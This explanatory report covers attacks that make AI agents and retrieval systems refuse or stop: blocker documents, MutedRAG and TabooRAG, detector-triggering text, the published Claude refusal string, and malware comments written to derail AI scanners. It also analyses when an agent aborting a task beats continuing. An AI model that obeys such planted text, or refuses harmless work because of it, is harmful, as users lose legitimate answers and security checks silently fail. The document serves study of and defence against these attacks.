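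This ratio is likely to get worse as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost never obeyed the attacker on AgentDyn, even with no added defence. A detector could prevent very few successful attacks on such a model, but it would still discard the genuine data in every result it flagged.

AgentDyn also tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. Under attack, Meta SecAlign completed 53.4% of tasks, compared with 6.2% for the original model, and obeyed the attacker in 9.0% of cases instead of 11.9%. However, its completion rate without attacks also rose, from 10.0% to 55.0%. Learning to ignore injections can't explain such a large improvement on tasks that contain none, so the training must have changed something else. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the user's work the defence itself saved.

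### Training an agent to ignore the text and carry on

A trained agent still sees the whole document, so it can learn to ignore the injected instruction and use the rest. But training can also teach it to give up. He and colleagues describe a common training reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but stops early gets 0, the same as one that sends the security code, even though the two mistakes need different corrections.

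They trained two small models on attacks collected by earlier automated systems, and both then completed fewer clean AgentDojo tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 40.2% to about 16% when it was trained to imitate recorded good runs, and to between 26% and 30% when it was trained with the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen3-4B started at 61.9% and lost between 1 and 12 percentage points.

PIPETTE makes two main changes to this kind of training. First, the agent learns to write out two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. PIPETTE also scores each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, by comparing how likely the model is to produce it under two opposite prompts:

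Token score = log(probability when told to ignore the injection ÷ probability when told to obey it)

If a token has a probability of 60% with a prompt to ignore the injection and 20% with a prompt to obey it, its score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.1 and training makes the token less likely. PIPETTE adds a limited version of this score to the reward for the whole run, so the model gets some credit for the words that continued the user's task even if it didn't finish the task.

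He and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on Qwen3-4B, using the ChatInject attack.

| Training | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole run only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the written checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Most of the improvement in security came from the ordinary reward. The written checks then added 11 points of utility under attack but hardly changed attack success any further, so most of that gain must have come from tasks the agent had been failing for reasons other than a successful attack. The token scores mainly helped on clean tasks, where the gain was only four tasks out of 97.

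Results were less favourable against stronger, adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence in use. He and colleagues used an automated search that tried up to 250 versions of the planted text on each of 40 cases and tracked the agent's responses. Without PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 97.5% of cases and obeyed the attacker in 40%. With PIPETTE, it completed the task in 87.5% and obeyed the attacker in 2.5%.

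Successful attacks fell from 16 to 1, and completed user tasks fell from 39 to 35 of 40. Double failures rose from at most one to four or five. Most people would accept that exchange, but users still lost work in cases where the undefended model usually completed both the user's task and the attacker's. With SecOPD, an earlier training method, the model completed 38 user tasks, and six attacks succeeded.

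The loss of four tasks may be due to chance. Even if PIPETTE lost four and gained none, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight, according to a standard paired test. The two scores also cover different mixes of runs. He and colleagues measured utility on the first version of the injected text that succeeded or, if none did, on the version that came closest. The undefended model's score therefore includes many runs in which the attack worked, while PIPETTE's comes almost entirely from runs in which it failed.

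The PIPETTE results for GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, show most clearly that a defence can stop an attack without saving the task. Under non-adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, PIPETTE training cut attack success from 47.3% to 2.2%. The share of user tasks completed under attack barely changed, from 25.0% to 24.2%, although the trained model completed 49.5% when there was no attack. Cases where both the attack and the user's task failed rose from at most 53% before training to at least 73% after it. The trained model rarely obeyed the planted text, but the text still kept it from finishing the user's task about as often as before.

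### False alarms on long tasks

A detector checks every tool result, so a small error rate adds up over a long task. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless results and aborts the run each time. A task with 18 tool results, the longest kind in AgentDojo, then has a 0.99¹⁸, or 83.5%, chance of avoiding a false alarm. The other 16.5% of such tasks end early without any attack.

| Harmless results wrongly flagged | Tasks aborted, 3 results | Tasks aborted, 7 results | Tasks aborted, 18 results |
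|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 60.3% |

To abort no more than 1% of the 18-result tasks, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless result in 1,800. This assumes the errors are independent, but they probably cluster, because a detector that mistakes one invoice reminder for an attack will tend to flag similar ones. Fewer tasks would then fail overall, but the agent might almost never work for someone whose job involves invoices.

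False alarms can greatly outnumber correct detections if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target one task in 1,000, every task has 18 tool results, and the detector catches 90% of injections. In 100,000 tasks, it would catch 90 attacks and abort about 16,500 harmless tasks, or more than 180 for every attack caught.

A detector that discards flagged results instead of aborting the task would still wrongly flag at least one result in the same 16.5% of tasks. It would do less harm if the agent could finish without the missing result or get the information another way, but AgentDyn's results suggest that agents often can't.

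### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker can stop an agent by triggering the detector meant to protect it. He only needs to put text that looks like an injection in something the agent will retrieve, such as a product review or a calendar invitation. The detector flags the text, and the surrounding software aborts the run or discards the data. The agent's own resistance to injection makes no difference, because the agent may never see the text.

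He and colleagues weren't testing this kind of attack, but their results for PromptGuard on Qwen3-4B show how it could work.

| Planted text | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, PromptGuard | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order to ignore earlier instructions | 46.0% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Similar order from another benchmark, InjecAgent | 46.0% | 17.9% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
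| Disguised as part of the agent's conversation (ChatInject) | 31.9% | 16.2% | 46.2% | 0.2% |
| Posing as an important note from the user | 50.5% | 37.6% | 27.4% | 20.0% |
| Similar note that refers to the agent's tools | 48.1% | 36.4% | 41.9% | 31.2% |

PromptGuard almost completely stopped the attacks in the first three rows, but the agent completed less than 20% of the user's tasks under them. The two notes often got past PromptGuard, yet the agent completed more than 36% of the tasks. PromptGuard makes the plain order useless for stealing data but considerably more effective at stopping the user's work than it would be against an undefended agent.

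These alarms were correct, since the text did contain an injection. An attacker can also try to cause a false alarm by planting text that asks for nothing harmful. AgentDyn shows that this need not be difficult. Its clean tasks contain only harmless instructions, yet GPT-4o completed none of them with the ProtectAI detector in place. Such a false alarm would be hard to blame on anyone, because the text that caused it would look innocent to an investigator.

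A more sensitive detector makes this attack easier, and so does a policy of aborting on any alarm. The attacker can also cause repeated failures with little effort, because the text stays in place and the detector will normally flag it on every scan. Someone who can post a review on a popular site might disrupt every agent that reads the page and uses the same detector.

Defences that don't judge the text aren't open to this attack. CaMeL isolates all outside text, whether or not it looks suspicious, and a tool filter selects the tools before the agent reads anything. MELON may be vulnerable in a different way. It runs the agent with and without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. An attacker who can guess the user's task might therefore plant an instruction to perform one of the task's ordinary steps. The agent would then take that step in both runs, and MELON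 could block it as an attack.

### When stopping is the better outcome

A defence that reduces how much work an agent finishes can still be the right choice if a successful injection would do more harm than a lost task. If an agent has permission to transfer money, stopping a legitimate task by mistake wastes some of the user's time, while a successful injection could cost the user her savings. The same applies if the agent can delete files or send confidential documents, since a disclosure can't be undone.

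Stopping is better on average when:

Chance of the attacker's action if the agent continues × harm it would cause > chance of finishing the user's task × value of the task

Suppose an agent finds a suspicious instruction while doing a job worth $20, and has an 80% chance of finishing if it continues. The expected value of continuing is $16, before subtracting any expected loss from the attack. If the attacker could transfer $5,000, stopping is better when the chance of that transfer exceeds 0.32%. If the worst outcome is a bad restaurant recommendation that costs the user $10, continuing is better however likely that outcome is.

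Current defences don't reliably meet the stricter of these thresholds. Under ordinary attacks on AgentDojo, average attack success rates for PIPETTE's four models ranged from 0.4% to 2.2%. Under the most effective adaptive search, the rates were 2.5% to 10% for the three models He and colleagues tested. These rates are impressive for a system that keeps working, but too high for an agent that reads hostile text and can move $5,000 without approval.

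An agent that suspects an attack can often continue its task with fewer tools instead of abandoning it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in many of their cases the user's task only required reading information, while the attacker's required changing or sending something. An agent that finds a suspicious calendar entry could therefore lose access to email and payments for the rest of the run and still summarise the appointments. The summary might contain a false statement from the attacker, but the code and the money would be safe.

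This compromise doesn't work when the user's own task involves the dangerous action. If she asks the agent to pay a bill that contains a suspicious instruction, the software can't remove the payment tool without making the task impossible. It can still let the agent read the bill and prepare the payment, then hold the transfer until she approves it. This is less convenient for her, but the task would fail only if she didn't respond in time.

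Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that books a non-refundable flight and then aborts at a suspicious hotel listing leaves the user with a flight and nowhere to stay. The safest time to stop is before the first action that can't be undone, so a cautious agent would read as much of the outside material as it can before committing the user to anything.

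## Can an attacker make refusal or stoppage the goal?

An attacker can make refusal or stoppage the goal when targeting systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, planted one document per question and stopped GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from answering 68% to 95% of the questions it had answered without the attack. There is much less evidence for agents that use tools.

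### Why denial asks less of the attacker

To steal the security code in the calendar example, an attacker needs an agent that can find the code and send email. He also has to know that the code exists and have an address to receive it. An attacker who only wants to stop the user from getting her summary needs none of this. He succeeds if the agent refuses, crashes, asks a pointless question or summarises the wrong day, and he doesn't have to know which will happen.

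Some defences against data theft also do little against an attacker who wants the agent to refuse or stop. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWatcher* that defences such as CaMeL and DRIFT mainly restrict where data can go, so they can't stop attacks that leave the flow of data unchanged. Making the agent send a useless reply is probably one such attack, since the agent was going to reply to the user anyway.

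However, to stop a task, an attacker has to get the agent to read the planted text during that task, and the text has to outweigh genuine material that answers the user's question. An attacker who wants to steal something can often wait for any task that leads the agent to the planted text.

### Blocker documents

Most of the experiments use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection for the passages most similar to the user's question, often five, and adds them to the prompt a language model uses to answer. Anyone who can add to the collection, for example by posting a review or editing a wiki, can try to get a passage into that prompt.

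*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can make a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system refuse to answer a particular question. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. The paper argues that a refusal suits this attacker better than a false answer, because models often refuse and a refusal gives the user nothing to fact-check.

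The blocker starts with a copy of the question, which got it retrieved more than 97% of the time. The rest is 50 tokens that a program searches for over up to 1,000 rounds. In each round, the program picks one token at random, tries 32 replacements, sends the question to the system with each, and keeps the version whose reply is closest to a chosen refusal.

Shafran and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions (based on Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (based on web pages). Depending on the setup, the blockers prevented the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before.

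Telling a model to ignore the other passages and claim not to know the answer sometimes worked better than telling it to refuse on safety grounds, and stopped it from answering up to 90% of questions. In one setup, the first instruction stopped Mistral from answering 82% of questions, while the second stopped only 21%. An attacker who doesn't care how the system fails can choose whichever failure is easiest to cause.

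These blockers had serious weaknesses:

- A blocker built against one model stopped at most 19% of questions on another of the six, and at most 13% on larger or proprietary models.
- The optimised text was mostly gibberish. Its average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents.
- Rewording the user's question reduced the success rate to 16% or less.
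- Building a blocker took thousands of queries to the target system, which its operator might notice.

In a test on 20 questions, training against prompt injection with SecAlign reduced the optimised blockers' success rate to between 5% and 20%, but training with an earlier method, StruQ, often increased it.

### Using the model's safety training against the user

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, found a simpler way to cause refusals. Their attack, MutedRAG, plants a passage that directs the model from the user's question to a dangerous request, such as one about making a weapon. The model refuses, and the user receives that refusal in reply to a harmless question.

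The tests covered eight models and 13,297 questions from Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. With one planted passage per question, the attack stopped 65% to 97% of answers on HotpotQA, but only about 25% to 69% on the other two datasets. For GPT-4, it stopped 79% of answers on HotpotQA and about 25% on each of the others. An attacker who knew the retrieval model could also use one passage for several questions. On HotpotQA, 785 passages covered 4,232 questions and still stopped 92% of GPT-3.5's answers.

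The HotpotQA figures may overstate the damage. The system declined 43% of that dataset's questions without an attack, and Suo and colleagues excluded those. But it probably came close to declining some of the remaining questions too, and might have declined them on a second run without an attack.

Rewording the question and retrieving more passages both failed as defences, and slightly increased the attack's success in the main tests. Measuring perplexity was more useful, because the abrupt change of subject made the planted text look unnatural.

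This attack mostly fails on newer models. When Li and colleagues repeated it on GPT-5.2, the attack stopped 2% to 6% of answers, although the system retrieved the planted passage at least 82% of the time. It still stopped 68% to 75% of answers from Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model.

### Refusal without an instruction

TabooRAG, an attack by Li and colleagues, plants a document that makes the user's question look risky to answer. The document contains no instructions. If the user asks who someone is, for example, it might describe a court order protecting that person's identity. Other documents associate the subject of the question with physical harm or social prejudice.

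The attacker has one language model write the document and tests it on his own RAG system. Once the document ranks among the top three passages and makes that system decline the question, he plants it in the target's collection. He never has to query the target. This method took about 9 model calls per document, compared with about 3,900 when Li and colleagues ran the method of Shafran and colleagues.

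The tests covered nine models, using 200 questions from each of the same three datasets. TabooRAG kept each system from answering between 46% and 95% of the questions it had answered without the attack. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, with and without PromptGuard screening new documents before they entered the collection. WDoS is an earlier attack that puts an instruction to refuse inside a warning about unreliable sources.

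| Attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA | With screening (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised blocker | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 5.0%, 4.6%, 6.5% |
| MutedRAG | 5.6% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 0.0%, 2.0%, 3.1% |
| WDoS | 25.0% | 8.5% | 87.7% | 0.0%, 1.3%, 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% | 73.1%, 67.8%, 76.0% |

Explicit instructions can still stop a recent model. WDoS did badly on the first two datasets largely because the system retrieved its document for only 36% of questions in the first and 16% in the second. On HotpotQA, where the system always retrieved the document, WDoS beat TabooRAG on eight of the nine models. However, PromptGuard easily recognised its instruction.

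The percentages cover only the questions that GPT-5.2 answered without an attack. Judging by the published figures, that was 108, 153 and 65 of the 200 questions in each dataset. TabooRAG reduced the share of all 200 questions answered by about 41, 52 and 31 percentage points. Its success rate was highest on HotpotQA, but the overall loss there was the smallest. These losses include both right and wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the utility losses in AgentDojo.

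TabooRAG also transferred between models far better than the original blockers. Documents tested only against Llama-3-8B stopped 83% of GPT-5.2's answers on Natural Questions. Across all pairs of different models, the rate ranged from 42% to 85%. GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and judged the refusals, which might have made the attack look stronger against GPT-5.2 itself. But documents written by five other models without GPT-5.2's help still stopped 42% to 66% of its answers.

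Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse over similar kinds of risk. The results fit that explanation, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that a plausible false document misleads most models. The success rate also includes any reply that gives no real answer, so some of the counted cases may be unrelated to safety training.

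None of the six defences tested against TabooRAG worked well on all three datasets. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate on MS-MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8%, but made almost no difference on the other two. A fake-news classifier reduced the success rate on Natural Questions from 76.3% to 53.7%, but barely changed it on MS-MARCO. Having a model check whether each refusal was justified had almost no effect, because the planted document supplied a plausible justification.

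The attacker still has to predict roughly what the user will ask and needs a separate document for each question. The experiments tested systems that retrieve passages once and then answer. An agent could instead search again or consult another source, though it might find the same document.

### Invented obstacles

A false report of a technical problem can also stop the user's work. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests the same two kinds of false excuse as *PISmith*, under the names "access denial" (such as an expired subscription or exhausted quota) and "infrastructure failure" (such as a database timeout). Each kind makes up a quarter of the attacks, and the rest try to insert phishing links or advertisements.

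This design could show whether denial is easier to achieve than other goals, but the main results combine all four categories. They still imply a minimum success rate for the denial attacks. GPT-5 did what the attacker wanted in 70% of cases on SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Phishing and advertising attacks make up half of all cases, so even if every one of them succeeded, successful denial attacks must account for another 20% of all cases. Denial attacks make up the other half, so at least 40% of them succeeded.

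But GPT-5 also answered the user's question in 81% of cases. Even if all its failures occurred under denial attacks, those attacks prevented at most 38% of the answers. The table shows upper bounds calculated the same way for other models, all of which answered nearly every question when not under attack.

| Model | User's question answered under attack | Attack success, all categories | Denial attacks that succeeded | Answers prevented by denial attacks |
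|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% | At least 84% | At most 86% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65% | 83% | At least 66% | At most 70% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 70% | At least 40% | At most 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 31% | At most 62% | At most 6% |

Repeating a false notice is therefore different from denying the user an answer. In at least 51% of all GPT-5 cases, the model did what the attacker wanted and also answered the user's question. A user who is falsely told that her subscription has expired may be confused, but she still gets her answer below the notice.

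Removing the planted text can restore most of the lost work. Across 13 datasets, Qwen3-4B's average utility score was 0.74 without attacks and 0.57 when the attacker's request was planted unmodified. PISanitizer, which tries to remove injected instructions before the model reads them, raised the score under attack to 0.71. It was much less effective against an adaptive attack that rewrote the planted text after each failure and succeeded in 86% of cases.

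PromptGuard's results on AgentDojo showed that a detector can cause the stoppage this attacker wants. Geng and colleagues don't report utility under attack for the detectors they tested, so we can't tell from their results how much legitimate work those detectors would stop.

The same problem affects AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the text that led to each of an agent's actions and checks it against written rules. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while utility without attacks fell only from 73% to 71%. It can halt the agent when it detects an injection, but it identifies the suspected instruction, so an operator could remove that text and let the agent continue.

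### Hidden text in peer review

The person who plants the text isn't always trying to harm the system's legitimate users. For example, hidden text in an academic paper can interfere with reviewers who paste the paper into a chatbot and submit the output as their own review, which many publishers forbid.

In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 tests on machine-learning papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed instructions hidden in the papers in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and instructions near the beginning of a paper had more influence. These rates combine several kinds of instruction, so they don't show how often a chatbot would obey an instruction to refuse.

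Conference organisers can use hidden text to mark or detect reviews written by AI, just as authors can use it to get a favourable review. The Transmitter (2026) reports that one such effort by organisers caught hundreds of reviewers misusing language models for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Some researchers objected that organisers who set such traps are treating reviewers as suspects.

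Organisers could also hide text that makes a chatbot decline to review the paper at all. This would work the same way as a denial-of-service attack, but the refusal would enforce the conference's rules. The chatbot couldn't easily tell the two apart, since in both cases someone other than its user has written text to stop it from doing what the user asked.

### Refusals that anyone can trigger

If a model refuses whenever a dangerous topic appears in its prompt, no matter who wrote it, anyone who can add text to the prompt can make the model refuse. Shafran and colleagues found some evidence that safety training increases this risk. Of the three 7-billion-parameter models they compared, Llama-2 had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness, and was the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off between trustworthiness and resistance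 to blocking.

MutedRAG's poor results on GPT-5.2 suggest that developers can avoid the crudest version of the problem. A model can refuse a dangerous request from its user and still answer a harmless question when a retrieved passage contains a dangerous request. To do this, its response must depend on where the request came from as well as what it is about.

TabooRAG is harder to deal with because it gives the model a false reason for caution, and similar reasons are sometimes true. A genuine court order might protect a witness's identity, and a model that ignored it could put her in danger. The model may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the order exists.

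An operator could find the document responsible for a refusal by repeating the question with a different retrieved passage removed each time. If the system answers only when one passage is missing, that passage probably caused the refusal. With five passages, this test takes up to five more model calls per refusal, and it can fail if the attacker has planted two documents. It also can't show whether the restriction is genuine.

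The operator could instead decide in advance which sources have the authority to restrict an answer. A notice from its own legal department might count. If the notice appeared in a public upload, the model could treat it as only a claim, answer from the other passages, and mention that one document describes a restriction. But a genuine warning from an outsider wouldn't stop the model either.

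## Has injected text stopped AI systems outside the laboratory?

Injected text has stopped at least one AI agent in ordinary use, although the only account comes from the agent itself. After someone posted a short string of characters on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, its scheduled runs kept failing, and finding the cause took about twelve hours of debugging. In 2026, security companies also found malware containing text apparently written to stop AI models from analysing it. Tests suggest that such text can stop some models, but nobody has publicly identified a deployed security product that failed because of it.

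### The Claude refusal test string

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses classifiers that can cut off Claude's answer partway through. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that, from the Claude 4 models onwards, the software running Claude then receives the stop reason "refusal" with no explanation. Developers need to check that their software can handle a half-finished answer, so Anthropic published a string that reliably triggered a refusal. They could then run this test without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules.

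Anyone who could get the string into text that Claude would read could stop Claude. The string contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore planted instructions would not have helped. Frichette lists documents, support tickets, error logs and shared chats among the places an attacker might put it. He also points out that a dishonest customer could put it in their own session to stop an automated compliance check.

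The string could keep causing refusals long after Claude first read it. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the software usually resends the saved conversation with each one. If an agent reads a calendar entry containing the string on Monday, the software may send that entry again on Tuesday, along with an unrelated question about train times, and Claude will refuse again. Deleting the calendar entry doesn't help, because a copy is still in the conversation history. A benchmark that starts every task with an empty history would count only Monday's failure.

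An AI agent called tom describes a real case in *The Refusal String Attack*. The agent used Claude, ran on a schedule, and regularly fetched its Wikipedia talk page, a discussion page that other people can edit. Someone posted the string there with a remark about testing the "claude killswitch". After that, each run that fetched the page died without an error message, as it might have from a timeout or a bug.

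The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which misleadingly suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task didn't fix the problem, probably because earlier runs had saved the string in its history. The operator eventually cleared the history and added code to replace the string before it reached the model. The account is plausible because the failures match Frichette's description, but the agent wrote it, and a language model can get details wrong.

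Other people used the string to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of AI-generated spam, added it to every page of the site. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged the conversation. These tests were informal and don't show whether the spam decreased. The chat would also have paused for a reader who wanted Claude to summarise a post.

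In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when the page formatted it as code, but Frichette says it works anywhere in the prompt. Both could be right if the software that fetches web pages changes ordinary text before Claude receives it.

Malware authors adopted the string too. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports in *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) that the string appeared in leaked code from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. It was apparently meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the worm.

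Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer works. The patch was fairly easy because it only had to deal with one published string. Stopping attackers from causing refusals with text about weapons is harder, because Claude is supposed to refuse real requests for help with weapons.

### Malware written to stop AI analysis

Many security teams now ask a language model whether a suspicious file is dangerous. A malware author can put text for the model in a code comment without changing what the malware does, because the computer skips comments when it runs the program.

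Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveys malware of this kind for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. The survey covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The technique seems uncommon, since Talos was looking for these samples and found only four or five a month, although it may have missed text that its searches didn't recognise.

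The technique is also easy to copy. The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment written for AI systems, its author claimed that the file only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers.

The FRUITSHELL comment was meant to make the malware look harmless. In the four cases below, all reported in 2026, the attackers seem to have wanted the model to stop its analysis or lose track of it.

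| Case | Planted text | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| Packages on PyPI (June) | Fake system instructions and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons | Make the model refuse, or confuse its analysis |
| macOS.Gaslight (June) | 38 fake system messages about errors and security warnings | Make the model abort, shorten or refuse the analysis |
| GuardBreaker (August) | A request for help making a nuclear weapon | Make the model refuse before it examines the malicious code |
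| An npm package (by September) | A stock phrase repeated tens of thousands of times | Fill the space available for the model's input |

In *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, Socket, a company that scans software packages, describes an attack through PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers install software. Socket found 23 malicious package versions in addition to 37 malicious files it had already reported. Some were altered versions of real bioinformatics packages. The malware stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers.

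The weapons text was in a comment at the top of the malicious file. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud Hades wave hits six PyPI bioinformatics packages* found that, in one package, the comment took up the first 99 lines of a file of about 5.4 megabytes. Socket's researchers thought it might disrupt scanners that give a model the start of a file without clearly marking the text as untrusted. But they said it was "not a magical bypass", because tools that look for suspicious code patterns would still work, as SC Media also reported in *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*.

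Socket shows its own AI scanner correctly flagging one package from this campaign. But that package didn't include the file with the weapons text, so the result doesn't show that the scanner can withstand such text.

**macOS.Gaslight** gives an attacker remote control of a Mac and can steal browser data and saved passwords. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. It contains fake messages that report problems such as an expired token, a full disk and insufficient memory. Their formatting imitates the software that runs an AI analyst, so the model might treat them as real reports about its session.

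SentinelLABS examined the program's code without running it, and did not report testing the messages on a model. Conventional scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products, still hadn't detected the program a month after someone uploaded it. The fake messages probably didn't cause this, because they target language models, which these scanners don't use.

The security company ESET found a technique it calls **GuardBreaker** in a script used against a target in Ukraine. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the script downloads a program that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, uses to install more malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group usually attacks transport and energy organisations. It also passes victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

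ESET infers that the attackers expected an AI system to be among the target's defences. That would fit the group's usual caution, since its malware in other recent attacks checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. But the comment shows only what the attackers hoped would happen. BugsToday notes in *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) that no public report names a model or security product that GuardBreaker has bypassed.

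npm is JavaScript's equivalent of PyPI. ESET describes an npm package whose author repeated a short phrase before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Socket reports that the package also contained a prompt injection and comments intended to trigger safety filters, so its author may have been trying several methods to see which worked.

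If the phrase takes up five tokens, 40,000 repetitions add 200,000 tokens to the file, leaving no room for the malicious code in a context window of that size. The effect also depends on the software around the model. Some scanners would cut the file short and show the model only the repeated phrase, while others might return an error. A scanner that divides the file into sections could still find the code.

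### What happened when researchers tested the text

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct test. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells software for managing and checking packages. He gave several models a file from a related wave of Shai-Hulud malware on npm. The file began with text imitating classified documents about weapons.

Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every mode Cohen tried, including the chatbot and Claude Code. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's answer when he used the programming interface (API). ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read the whole file and pointed out the planted text and the hidden code. Cohen published these results in June, after the patch to Claude's refusal test string, so attackers apparently no longer needed that string to stop Claude.

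The blocked models may have recognised the malware. Cohen watched some of the answers as they appeared and saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code and the planted text before the filter replaced the unfinished answer with a refusal.

Cohen also explains that many filters assess the whole input at once, so they would react to the text even if it were at the end of the file. Putting it first matters mainly for an agent that reads the file in sections, because the agent may stop before it reaches any code.

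This small test doesn't show how often the planted text would work. Cohen compared different models on one file but didn't test a copy without the planted text. Some of the refusals could have been reactions to the malware itself, because safety filters often restrict malware as well as weapons.

In Talos's tests, even the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of runs. Those outcomes can include the model calling malware harmless as well as refusing, so the figure isn't a refusal rate.

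Fetterman adds that defenders can always detect the technique because the text has to be readable. That is true in principle, but a simple search for known phrases would miss rewordings or translations.

### Planted text can also expose the malware

Ordinary software rarely contains messages to AI security systems, so adding one can make malware easier to identify. In *Two Years, 17K Downloads*, the security company Koi describes an npm package containing a sentence that told AI systems the code was legitimate. The program never used the sentence, and Koi's scanner flagged the package because of it.

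An earlier attempt also failed. In 2025, the security company Check Point found malware that contained an instruction for AI systems to report it as clean. TechRadar reported in *This new malware has developed a spooky way* that Check Point tested the file on an AI analysis system, which still identified it as malicious.

Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, reports mixed results from a much larger experiment in *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026). In March 2026, its researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of notices to AI systems in several languages. They then added similar comments to 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive, and made 18,400 calls to seven models to see how often each identified them as such.

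Without added comments, the models identified 67.3% of the scripts on average. This rate fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%. For one of the cheaper models, only 20 comments lowered the rate from 90% to 67%. The researchers concluded that a few false assurances could mislead a model, while a large number would make it more likely to flag the script.

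File size could explain part of this pattern. Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models were worse at judging large files. They identified nearly all scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments. The group with few comments relative to file size may therefore have contained the hardest files, and the group with many comments the easiest.

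Results for individual models give better evidence that the comments can backfire. When the researchers added 1,000 comments, one of the most advanced models identified 76% of the scripts, up from 67%. But another model did worse with comments than without them, no matter how many the researchers added. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the file therefore can't be sure the comments will help.

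The experiment measured whether models gave the wrong verdict, not whether the comments stopped them from giving a verdict at all. Cloudflare excluded responses that didn't follow the required format, which would probably include most refusals. A model that refused to analyse half the scripts and judged the rest correctly could therefore have had a perfect score.

The size results suggest that a scanner could fail on the PyPI malware even if its model ignored the weapons text. The file that Endor Labs examined was 5.4 megabytes, well above the size at which the models in Cloudflare's tests missed most malicious scripts, though the programs and tests were different.

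### When no answer looks like a clean result

The Wikipedia case and the malware cases share a weakness in the software around the model. The Wikipedia agent's output did not show that a planted string had stopped it. The consequences can be worse when a malware scanner stops, because its user may think the check has finished.

Suppose a scanner uses a model to list anything suspicious in a package, and approves the package if the list is empty. If the model refuses to answer, a scanner that wasn't programmed to handle refusals may treat the missing list as an empty one and approve the package. Cohen warns about this mistake of interpreting "no answer" as "nothing found". The attacker then gets the same result as if he had persuaded the model that the malware was safe.

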